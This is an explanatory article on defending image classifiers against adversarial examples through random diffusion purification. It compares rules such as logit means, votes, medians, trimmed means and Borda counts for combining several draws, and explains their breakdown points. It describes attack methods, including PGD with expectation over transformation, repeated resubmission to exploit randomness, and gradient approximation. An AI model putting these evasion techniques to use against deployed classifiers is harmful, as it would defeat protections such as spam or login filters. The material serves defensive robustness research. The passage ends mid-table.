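# Combining predictions over many random reconstructions of an input to resist adversarial attack

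## What is a defence by random reconstruction, and why combine several outputs?

A defence by random reconstruction protects a machine-learning classifier against inputs that someone has altered to make it err. The defence damages each input at random, usually by adding noise, then repairs the damage in the hope of removing the attacker's alteration along with the noise. Each repaired copy is called a reconstruction, or draw. Because the damage is random, two draws from the same input differ slightly and can receive different labels. Many defences therefore make several draws, classify each one and combine the predictions. Most of the research is on images, though the same method exists for text.

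### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that the classifier labels wrongly. Researchers define "close" by choosing a measure of distance and a budget, which is the furthest the attacker may move the input. The most common measure is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. A colour pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker can change every number at once, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them. Thousands of small, well-chosen changes can together make the classifier mislabel a picture of a frog that a person still sees as a frog.

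Budgets are set by convention and vary between tests. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, 4/255 is usual. Other tests use ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance over all the numbers. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) allow changes of up to 64/255 when they attack product photos on a web-shop page, since a shopper may notice such a change and still recognise the product.

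The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each number of the input. The attacker then shifts every number slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings any changes that exceed the budget back within it, and repeats the process tens or hundreds of times. AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, is the usual test.

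How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, distinguish a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the system's internals, from a white-box attacker, who can obtain everything about both the classifier and the defence. "Grey-box" covers everything in between, so papers need to define it. Lin and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the model and its task but not the defence in front of it.

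Attacks on random defences also differ in whether the attacker knows the noise. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular values that the defence will use. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a purifier that runs without randomness and includes a test against a stronger attacker, who also has the random number generator.

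An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including the rule that combines its outputs. Adaptive attacks are the right test of whether a defence works, because an attack built against the classifier alone shows only how well the defence resists attackers who don't know about it.

### Purification step by step

The best-known defence of this type is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained on clean images to turn noise back into pictures, to clean an input before classification. This is called purification, and it works as follows.

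The defender chooses a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). The defence then mixes the incoming image x′ with fresh Gaussian noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε

Here α starts at 1 and shrinks as t* grows. Next, the diffusion model runs backwards from t* to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and, in the standard version, adds a little fresh randomness. The result goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

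For attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. Under the noise schedule that Lee and Kim list, the first tenth of the process keeps about 95% of the image's strength and adds noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which presents a close relative of DiffPure, describes the noise as something that "submerges" the perturbation.

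The added noise submerges the perturbation but does not remove it. If x′ is the clean image x plus a perturbation δ, then the formula puts the same term, √α · δ, into every noisy copy, whatever noise ε is drawn. Whether δ remains in the reconstruction depends on the denoiser.

Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as noise increases. The proof covers the whole path towards pure noise, but it does not quantify the difference that remains at t* = 0.1. More noise would hide more of the attack, but also more of the picture. In one of their comparisons, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under attack) from 77.43% to 81.40%, but reduced clean accuracy (the share without an attack) from 91.03% to 89.02%.

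Earlier defences often used only half of this method. Some randomly transformed images, for instance by resizing them, without restoring them. Others rebuilt images with a generative model. PixelDefend used one that works pixel by pixel, and *Defense-GAN* (2018) used a generative adversarial network. A third group masked parts of the input and filled the gaps. MaskPure, described in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), does this for text by repeatedly masking random words and refilling them with a language model. Most of the image defences performed badly against attacks that took them into account. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of one random-transformation defence to 0% and that of PixelDefend to 9%.

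### Why a single draw is unsafe

The original DiffPure purifies once and classifies once. Suppose a single random purification of some altered image has a 5% chance of failing. An attacker who submits the same file 20 times gets 20 fresh purifications, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The attacker needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the defence. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

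The calculation is exact for one image, because fresh noise makes the draws independent once the input is fixed. It does not hold for a whole test set, because some images fail often and others almost never. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues report that DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was 90.98% averaged over draws, but 76.56% when an image had to be classified correctly in all ten of ten draws. If every image had the same 9% risk of error per draw, only about 39% would have been classified correctly all ten times. The risk is therefore mostly concentrated in a minority of fragile images, and an attacker tries to make more images fragile.

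How much this matters depends on how freely an attacker can retry. Wang and colleagues have in mind a login system, where one success is enough. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, point out that a login system typically blocks an attacker after about ten attempts, whereas a spam or phishing filter that keeps no record of past submissions allows unlimited attempts.

One remedy is to use the same noise every time, so that an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an input. Lucas and colleagues recommend this wherever possible and tested it on DiffPure. With one fixed noise pattern, robust accuracy under a standard gradient attack was 67%, against 88% for the random original, and alternating among three patterns was enough to match the original. They take this as a sign that the robustness comes mostly from the denoising and little from the randomness. However, a white-box attacker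 can optimise against the exact noise that a fixed-noise defence will use.

The other remedy is to make many draws for each request and return one combined answer. If 11 draws vote on the image with the 5% failure rate, at least six must fail for the vote to fail, which happens about six times in a million. An attacker who resubmits the image 20 times still has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But if the attacker finds a perturbation that makes each draw fail 60% of the time, always towards the same wrong label, the vote fails 75% of the time, which is worse than using a single draw.

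Both effects show up in practice. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested the DiffPure type of defence on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with one draw and with 50 draws combined. Combining 50 draws raised accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% on clean images and from 80.39% to 86.08% under a weak attack that ignored how the purifier works, but lowered it from 45.69% to 42.75% under their strongest attack. Du and colleagues explain that more draws amplify the majority prediction, which can be wrong.

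### Three ways to count accuracy

Results in this field use several measures that look alike, and comparing one with another causes much confusion. For S test images with N draws each, let e(i, j) be 1 if the classifier gets draw i of image j wrong and 0 otherwise.

*Single-draw accuracy*, 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ e(1, j), counts one draw per image. It describes a service that purifies once and allows one attempt. It is also noisy. In three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 attacked images, single draws gave 48%, 57% and 58%, while the results with 50 draws stayed between 55% and 58%.

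*Worst-of-N accuracy* counts an image as a failure if any of its N draws fails, and equals 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(i, j). It describes a single-draw service where the attacker has N attempts and needs one success, so N should be at least the number of retries the service permits.

*Majority-vote accuracy* is the share of images whose most frequent label over the N draws is correct. It suits a service that makes all N draws itself and returns only the winning label. Kassis and colleagues propose it as the replacement for single purification, although their own attacks reduce it.

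For the same draws, worst-of-N accuracy cannot exceed majority-vote accuracy, because an image classified correctly on every draw is also classified correctly by majority vote. Single-draw accuracy can be higher or lower than majority-vote accuracy, as the 5% and 60% examples show. If a paper reports that accuracy fell from 60% to 25%, the attack may be better, or the paper may only have used a different measure.

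A vote that uses new noise for each request is still random, so an attacker can keep submitting the same input in the hope of a wrong label. Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, accuracy under repeated submission was lower than when the vote used fixed noise.

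### How an attacker copes with randomness, and how a test goes wrong

It might seem that random noise would defeat PGD, since the gradient the attacker computes belongs to one draw and the defence will use another. The answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker runs the defence K times with their own random noise, computes a gradient for each run, and follows the average:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ loss(f(Tₖ(x′)), y)

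where Tₖ is the k-th random reconstruction, f the classifier and y the true label. Quirks of individual draws tend to cancel in the average. What remains is the direction that hurts many draws at once.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, by averaging over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two. In a larger test with flat images, it gave each altered picture the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random rotations, rescalings and similar distortions, on average. A single fixed alteration can therefore work under many random changes that the attacker could not predict. However, EOT depends on the random draws sharing a weakness, and Wang and colleagues argue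 that in diffusion purification they often share one only partly.

A random defence may also score well because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also described a way around masking by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting adversarial examples against the original model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The warning signs they list include random guessing that finds adversarial examples gradient attacks miss, and a larger budget that does not help the attacker.

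Diffusion purification is prone to gradient masking for two reasons. Its gradients are random, and computing them through the long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Early tests therefore used approximations. The crudest is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which for purifiers commonly means computing the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. The weak attack behind the 86.08% above used this method. Nie and colleagues used the more accurate adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. Lee and Kim then attacked DiffPure with PGD and EOT, computing the gradients in two ways. Its robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients, but 46.84% with gradients taken directly through a shortened copy of the denoising process.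 *AMRM-Pure* (2026) warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences unless it has the full gradients.

This makes it hard to say what randomness contributes. In the original DiffPure experiments, a version with deterministic denoising kept 39.86% accuracy under attack, about 31 points less than the random one. The extra randomness may protect the classifier, or it may only have made the gradients less useful to the attacker. The same doubt applies to every rule for combining draws, since a rule that looks robust may just be hard to differentiate.

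A defender with N reconstructions has N labels, or N full sets of scores, and must choose a rule for combining them into one output, such as averaging, voting, taking a median or throwing out the extremes. The choice of rule matters even when nobody is attacking. Lin and colleagues ran one purifier in front of a model that answers questions about photographs containing text. Purification lowered accuracy on clean images by 10.8 points when scored as an average over four draws, and by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 draws. Some of that gap must come from the number of draws and some from the rule.

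## How do the rules for combining outputs work, and how many members must an attacker control?

A combination rule merges the predictions of several members. In a defence by random reconstruction, each member is one reconstruction of the input passed through the classifier. In other defences, a member can be a separate model, a single layer of a network or a part of the input.

A member gives every class a logit, which is an unbounded score, and the member's label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

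p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the logit for class k. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a negative margin means an error.

One example is enough to compare most of the rules. Suppose a defence makes five reconstructions of a photograph of a dog, and the classifier has only two classes, dog and car. For four of the reconstructions, the classifier outputs logits of (2, 0), meaning 2 for dog and 0 for car. An attacker controls the fifth output and sets it to (0, 12). A real attacker would instead alter the photograph, which affects all five reconstructions, but statisticians designed the standard robust rules for cases like this example, where a few outputs are arbitrarily wrong and the rest are fine.

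### Averaging logits or probabilities

The logit mean averages each class's logits over the N members and picks the highest result:

score(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ z(i, k)

where z(i, k) is member i's logit for class k. In the example, dog scores (4 × 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6 and car scores 12/5 = 2.4. Car wins, although four of the five draws have the label dog. The four good draws contribute 8 in total to dog, so any car logit above 8 on the fifth draw would have been enough, and the rule puts no cap on that number. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, give this weakness as a reason to avoid the logit mean: an attacker can put all their effort into fooling one member very strongly.

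The probability mean applies softmax to each member before averaging:

score(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ p(i, k)

Each good draw now gives dog a probability of 0.88, and the attacked draw gives it 0.000006. The average for dog is about 0.70, so dog wins. Raising the attacker's 12 to 1,200 would change almost nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. Dog's average is still 0.53 with two draws fully corrupted, but with three it falls to 0.35 and dog loses.

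The two averages differ so much because applying softmax to the averaged logits gives the same result as multiplying the members' probabilities for each class, taking the Nth root and rescaling. A factor close to zero makes the whole product small, so the fifth draw's 0.000006 is almost enough to rule out dog on its own, whereas it is only one low number among five when the probabilities are added.

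Limiting how much each member can contribute therefore removes the single-outlier weakness, even without a median or vote. Softmax does this with almost no extra computation, since most classifiers compute it anyway. If a paper compares its new robust rule only with the logit mean, the gain it reports may be one that the probability mean would also have given.

The protection depends on how confident the uncorrupted members are. Suppose m of N members are fully corrupted and the others each give the correct class a probability q. With two classes, the correct class wins as long as (N − m) × q > N/2. At q = 0.88, the attacker needs to corrupt about 43% of the members. At q = 0.6, the attacker needs only 17%, so corrupting one member out of five is enough.

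### Votes, medians and other ways to limit a member

A majority vote counts labels and ignores everything else:

score(k) = number of members whose highest logit is for class k

Dog wins the example by four votes to one. Despite its name, majority voting requires only that the winner get more votes than any other class. Moving one member from the leader to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the number of members the attacker controls must be at least half the lead. If all five draws are labelled dog, the lead is five and the attacker needs three draws. If 100 draws split 40, 35 and 25 over three classes, the lead is also five, so three draws are again enough.

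A vote ignores confidence, so a draw that gives a class 51% probability counts as much as one that gives it 99%. Suppose two of the five draws give dog a probability of 0.99 and the attacker has nudged the other three to 0.49. Car wins the vote, but the probability mean gives dog 0.69. A vote defends well against an attacker who can move a few draws a long way, but poorly against one who can move most of the draws slightly.

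The per-class median takes the middle value for each class separately:

score(k) = medianᵢ z(i, k)

The logits for dog are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, with a median of 2, and those for car are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 12, with a median of 0. A defender can also take medians of probabilities. With two classes and an odd number of members, this gives the same label as a vote, because a class's median probability is above one half exactly when most members give that class a probability above one half. With more classes, the two rules can disagree.

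A trimmed mean sorts the N values for a class, drops the b lowest and the b highest, and averages the rest. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) sets b to a fraction β of N, rounded down, so with four members and β = 0.25, two values remain. Dropping one value from each end in the example gives dog 2 and car 0. The trimmed mean is the ordinary mean when b = 0 and the median when b is as large as possible. Each class is trimmed separately, so a member's value can be kept for one class and dropped for another.

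The geometric median avoids that mixing. It treats each member's whole set of scores as a point in space and finds the point v with the smallest total distance to all of them:

v = the point that minimises Σᵢ ‖z(i) − v‖

The decision is the class with the highest entry in v. In the example, v is exactly (2, 0) because more than half of the points coincide there, which makes that point the geometric median wherever the others lie. The geometric median also appears in proofs that a combined prediction is stable.

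A clipped mean caps each contribution and then averages. One version first subtracts the member's own highest logit, so that its preferred class has 0 and every other class has a negative score, and then raises anything below −c to −c:

score(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ max(z(i, k) − maxⱼ z(i, j), −c)

With c = 2, the good draws become (0, −2) and the attacked one becomes (−2, 0). Dog averages −0.4 and car −1.6, so dog wins. If c is above 8, the attacked draw makes car win again. If c is smaller than every member's gap between the two classes, each member contributes the same amount and the rule becomes a vote.

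### Shifting and scaling logits

The clipped mean subtracts each member's highest logit because the level of a member's logits is arbitrary. Adding the same number to all of them changes neither the label nor the probabilities. Multiplying them all by a positive number also keeps the label the same but changes the probabilities. For example, logits of (2, 0) give dog a probability of 0.88, while (20, 0) gives it almost exactly 1.

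Adding the same constant to all of one member's logits doesn't change which class has the highest mean logit, since it raises every class's mean equally, but it can change which class has the highest median. For example, if three members have logits (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) for dog and car, the medians are 1 for dog and 0 for car, so dog wins. Adding 5 to both of the second member's logits gives (6, 5). Dog's values are then 1, 6 and 0, with a median of 1, and car's are 0, 5 and 1.5, with a median of 1.5, so car wins even though no member's label or probabilities have changed. Subtracting each member's highest logit first gives (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−1.5, 0), whatever the shift, and dog wins again. CrossMax, the robust rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose, begins with this subtraction.

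Subtracting each member's largest logit turns the attacked draw (0, 12) into (−12, 0), but the gap is still 12, which is large enough to skew the logit mean. Softmax or clipping limits the gap. Dividing each member's logits by their spread also limits it, but then a nearly undecided member counts as much as a confident one, and with two classes the result is the same as a vote.

Scale causes trouble in practice too. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that combines predictions from different parties' models, some of which may return false outputs. One earlier method, CoPuR, repairs the models' logits with a neural network before combining them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to random guessing when corrupted members flipped their logits and the amplification of the flipped values rose from 1 to 16. The paper's own rule works on probabilities,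 which are bounded, and it stayed stable. It was also trained against corrupted outputs, so bounded inputs may not explain the whole difference.

### Influence and the breakdown point

Influence, one of two standard measures of how wrong data affect an estimate, is how far the estimate moves when one observation changes. Changing one number by d moves a mean of N numbers by d/N, so a large enough change can move the mean any distance. Making the largest number even larger doesn't change the median. When members' probabilities are averaged, one member can change any class's average by at most 1/N, because each probability lies between 0 and 1.

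The breakdown point describes how many bad observations make the estimate useless. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave the simple version for finite samples that most people now use. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it as follows. Take n observations, let an opponent replace k of them with any values at all, and find the smallest k for which the estimate T can move without limit:

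breakdown point = (1/n) × min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞}

Here x is the original sample and x′ is any sample that differs from it in at most k observations.

One bad observation can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n. The median and the geometric median both have a breakdown point of about one half. A trimmed mean that drops b values from each end has a breakdown point of (b + 1)/n, provided that b + 1 is at most half of n, because an attacker can place b + 1 bad values at the same end and trimming removes only b of them.

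Clipping can do equally well if it limits each observation's distance from the estimate, rather than clipping the scores against a fixed floor as the clipped mean above does. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) showed that a family of estimators that in effect clip this way has a breakdown point of one half. In these estimators, each observation's pull on the estimate is bounded and never weakens with distance.

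Some authors, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of observations that can be bad without doing unlimited harm. By that definition, the mean has a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/n, and the median of five numbers has a breakdown point of 2/5 instead of 3/5. Both definitions describe the same behavior, but anyone who compares figures from papers that use different definitions can be off by one member.

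The breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any rule that is translation equivariant, meaning that adding a constant to all the observations adds the same constant to the result. Davies and Gather illustrate the reason with a sample of six numbers: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is large. Either half of the sample could be the genuine one, and no equivariant rule can stay near both as λ grows. The limit doesn't apply to rules that are not equivariant. For example, a worthless estimator that always returns the same value never breaks down.

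This limits how useful the classical breakdown point is for classifiers. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average can't move arbitrarily far, and the probability mean never breaks down in the classical sense. Davies and Gather note more generally that knowing the possible range of an answer can give an estimator a breakdown point of 1. Yet three corrupted draws were enough to change the dog's label to car. Defenders need to know how many members the attacker must control to change the label, and that depends on the other members' outputs.

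The table gives both numbers. The last column shows how many of five draws, all starting at (2, 0), the attacker must set freely for car to win.

| Rule | Classical breakdown point | Draws needed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit mean | 1/N | 1 |
| Trimmed mean of logits, one value dropped at each end | 2/N | 2 |
| Per-class median of logits | about 1/2 | 3 |
| Geometric median of logits | about 1/2 | 3 |
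| Probability mean | does not apply (bounded) | 3 |
| Majority vote | does not apply (bounded) | 3 |
| Clipped mean with c = 2 | does not apply (bounded) | 3 |

With few members, these limits are easy to exceed. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, four clients train a shared model by sending updates to a server. When two of the four multiplied their updates by −10, half of the standard robust rules failed. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end has no guarantee against two malicious clients.

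### Why a small error can still change the label

Robust statistical methods are designed to keep an estimate close to the right value, but a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so even a small error in the estimate can change the prediction. Dhasade and colleagues give a counterexample with three members, whose probabilities for three classes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2 − 3ε, 3ε), where ε is small. The average is (1/2, 1/2 − ε, ε), so the first class wins. An estimate of (1/2 − ε, 1/2, ε) is only √2 × ε away from that average, but it makes the second class win.

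A per-class median can fail with much less finely tuned numbers. Suppose two good members have probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.51, 0.49, 0), and an attacker sets the third member's to (0, 1, 0). Both good members rank the first class highest, but its median is 0.40 (from 0.40, 0.51 and 0), while the second class wins with a median of 0.49 (from 0.30, 0.49 and 1). One corrupted member out of three has changed the label, although the median should tolerate one and each class's median lies within the range of the good members' values. A majority vote would have kept the first class.

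Whether the label survives depends on the margin and on how much the members disagree. Dhasade and colleagues prove that for a trimmed mean of probabilities, corrupting up to f of n members cannot change the label that the uncorrupted average would give, as long as the gap between that average's top two classes is at least

2 × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ, with κ = (6f/(n − 2f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

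Here σ is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for the class on which they differ most. With 17 members, four of them corrupt, the gap must be at least about 5.6σ. A gap of 0.28 is enough if σ is 0.05, but if σ is 0.2, the required gap is larger than 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The standard rules had surprisingly similar accuracy in the experiments. Four of 17 models returned false probabilities under six attacks, and the table shows each rule's accuracy (%) under the attack that lowered it most. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and AG-News is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

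| Rule, applied to probabilities | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Per-class median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Geometric median | 25.4 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |

The best robust rule beats the plain mean by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on AG-News, but results on CIFAR-10 and AG-News varied by roughly five to seven points between runs. Which rule is better also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100, the per-class median scored 62.9% and the mean 56.0% when the attack promoted the second most likely class. When the attack flipped logits, the median scored 65.8% and the mean 78.8%. Medians and votes can also lose accuracy when there is no attack.

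Dhasade and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine outputs while some of them are corrupt, and it did much better than any of the four rules. When in use, the network includes a trimmed mean. Its worst-case accuracies were 48.2%, 49.6% and 77.5%.

The plain mean can even be the best choice when each member can do only limited damage. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study workers who train a model together. Some have wrongly labelled data but otherwise follow the procedure, so the harm each can do is bounded. The paper proves that the mean then has a better error bound than the leading robust rules, provided that the workers' data differ enough. A likely reason is that a robust rule discards unusual honest workers along with the bad ones. Draws from one photograph are much more alike than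 these workers' data, so the result may not carry over to purification. It does show that a higher breakdown point is not in itself a reason to prefer a rule.

### Rank voting

Rank voting uses each member's full ordering of the classes but ignores the sizes of the scores. The best-known version is the Borda count, which Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), in *REGroup*, apply to the layers of a single network. With M classes, a voter gives M − 1 points to its first choice, M − 2 to its second and so on down to 0:

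score(k) = Σᵢ (M − rank of class k for voter i)

Tiwari and colleagues turn a layer into a voter by recording how it responds to 50 correctly classified training images of each class, which gives a typical response for each class. For a new image, they rank the classes by how closely the layer's response matches each typical response. They treat positive and negative responses separately, so each layer supplies two voters, and the last five layers supply ten.

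On ImageNet, REGroup reduced clean accuracy from 76% to 66% and raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 from 0% to 22%. A defence that applies ten random transformations to the image had a reported accuracy of 36% under the same budget. The attacks on REGroup were not adaptive, since they targeted the network's ordinary output and ignored the Borda count. On images that the network had originally classified correctly, REGroup scored 48% under an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. It scored 21% when the attack had to make the network more than 90% confident in the wrong label and could change the image by any amount.

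Tiwari and colleagues attribute part of REGroup's success to the Borda count's inherent robustness to noisy voters. The count is less robust to hostile voters when there are many classes. With two classes, it is the same as a majority vote. With M classes, a voter who ranks dog first and wolf second puts dog only one point ahead of wolf, while a hostile voter who ranks wolf first and dog last puts wolf M − 1 points ahead, the most any one voter can contribute. With 1,000 classes, nine good voters give dog a lead of nine points, and a tenth, hostile voter overturns it with 999. If the good voters always rank the same rival second, the attacker needs only about 1/M of the voters. If they usually rank the rival near the middle, the attacker needs about a third.

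Research on rankings in general has found the same kind of fragility. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, note that the classical breakdown point is of little use for rankings because no two rankings can be infinitely far apart. They instead use a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of the data that an attacker must change to move the result by a chosen distance. For one collection of rankings of four items, changing less than 5% of the data reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking, the one that disagrees least with the voters overall. As a remedy, they allow ties between items that the voters barely separate. A classifier that returns a single label can't report a tie, but it could abstain.

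The number of voters also matters. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) reports simulations with 100 to 500 voters and five to 15 items. Small groups gave a noisy consensus that a small share of bad voters could change, but a larger share was needed once voters greatly outnumbered items. REGroup, by contrast, has ten voters and 1,000 classes.

Another remedy is to remove outlying rankings before counting. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) scores each ranking by how central it is among all the rankings, drops those below a threshold and applies the Borda count to the rest. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, any sample that breaks the trimmed count also breaks the plain one. In the example with ten voters, trimming would remove the hostile ranking because it is far from the other nine.

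### Weighting members by how well they agree

All the rules so far give every member equal weight until its output is known. If some members are known to be unreliable, a defender can give them less weight. *SPOCC* (Albardan, Klein and Colot, 2019) measures each classifier's errors on labelled test data and sets out three properties that a combination should have. A member that only guesses should have no influence, a member that is wrong more often than chance should have its output corrected, and an exact copy of another member should add nothing. An ordinary vote lacks the third property, since ten copies of one classifier get ten votes. Past error rates help little with random reconstructions, because all the draws come from the same process and a draw goes wrong because of the particular image being classified.

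Agreement between members is something a defender can measure afresh on each input. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, use it in a defence called SAFER. The setting is a classifier that keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives, so that attacked images can also spoil later predictions. For each image, SAFER makes four randomly altered views and keeps the original as a fifth. Every altered view includes at least one blurring or smoothing step. SAFER then works as follows:

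1. It computes the network's internal features for every view and correlates each view's features with those of each other view, over a batch of images.
2. It averages these correlations to give each view a reliability score, and sets negative scores to zero.
3. It drops the view with the lowest score.
4. It averages the remaining views' probabilities, weighted by their scores.

Koziak and Guo tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, after altering every image to fool a separate model. With a standard self-adjusting classifier, accuracy was 27.83% without a defence and 76.78% with a plain average of the five views. Weighting the views by agreement raised it to 78.36%, and dropping the worst view raised it to 79.83%. About 49 of the 52 points gained came from averaging the five views, and the other three came from dropping the worst one. Compressing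 each image once as a JPEG, with no combining, reached 75.82%.

Dropping one view makes sense in SAFER because smoothing weakens the perturbation in the four altered views, which leaves it strongest in the original and makes the original the likely outlier. Koziak and Guo state this assumption. It would not hold for five purified draws, since they all go through the same process and none can be expected in advance to be the outlier. SAFER also computes one set of weights for a whole batch, so it cannot drop different views for different images in the same batch.

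Weighting by agreement favors the larger group, so it helps only while the corrupted members are a minority. Suppose features correlate perfectly within the good group and within the corrupted group, but not at all between the two. If one of five views is corrupted, its score is zero and SAFER drops it. If two are corrupted, SAFER drops one and gives the other 14% of the total weight. If three are corrupted, SAFER drops one of the two good views and gives the other 14%, whereas a plain average would give the two good views a combined 40%.

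Koziak and Guo also tried an adaptive attack with EOT. On the painting images, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 13% and 18% when the attacker used one random sample per step, and to 6% or 7% with eight. Accuracy fell at almost the same rate with a plain average of the same views as with SAFER's weighted average. They conclude that the weakness comes from the random views themselves and that the weighting rule makes little difference.

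## Does an attack on the input corrupt a few reconstructions or all of them?

Altering a photograph alters every reconstruction made from it, whereas breakdown points are defined for an attacker who controls some members and leaves the rest alone. How much a combination rule can help depends on whether the change makes a few reconstructions fail or most of them.

### A corrupted minority or a shared perturbation

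Suppose an attack corrupts only a minority of the reconstructions. A defence makes 101 draws and takes a majority vote between two classes, and the attacker controls 20 of the draws. If the other 81 each have a 5% chance of error, the vote fails only when at least 31 of them err by chance, which practically never happens.

With a shared perturbation, the attacker chooses one change δ to the image x, and the defence then makes all its draws from x + δ with fresh noise. The attacker therefore doesn't fully control any single draw. Given x + δ, the draws are independent, and each goes wrong with the same probability p, which the attacker tries to raise through the choice of δ.

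A high breakdown point gives no protection against a shift that affects every member. Suppose car's logit is 0 in all five draws of the dog photograph, and dog's logits are 3, 2.4, 2, 1.6 and 1. The mean, median and trimmed mean for dog are all 2. If the perturbation lowers each of dog's logits by 2.2, all three fall by the same amount, to −0.2, because they are translation equivariant, the same property that caps the breakdown point at one half. Car then wins under all three rules, and also wins the vote, three to two. Real perturbations affect some draws more than others, so the rules won't always fail together, but none of them can undo a change that most members share.

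Every noisy copy that DiffPure makes still contains the attacker's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the noise is about five times as large as an 8/255 change to any single number, but the noise at each number is independent of the rest, while the attacker coordinates all 3,072. Along the perturbation's own direction, a full-budget attack has a length of about 0.95 × 0.063 × √3,072 = 3.3 after noising, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation is roughly ten times the noise level. The denoiser may still remove it, because most such patterns don't look like part of a natural picture, so the attacker has to find one that the denoiser keeps.

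### When more draws help and when they hurt

With two classes and an odd number N of draws, the vote fails with probability

P(wrong) = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over every j above N/2

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of N. The table gives the chance that the vote is wrong.

| Error rate per draw, p | 1 draw | 11 draws | 101 draws |
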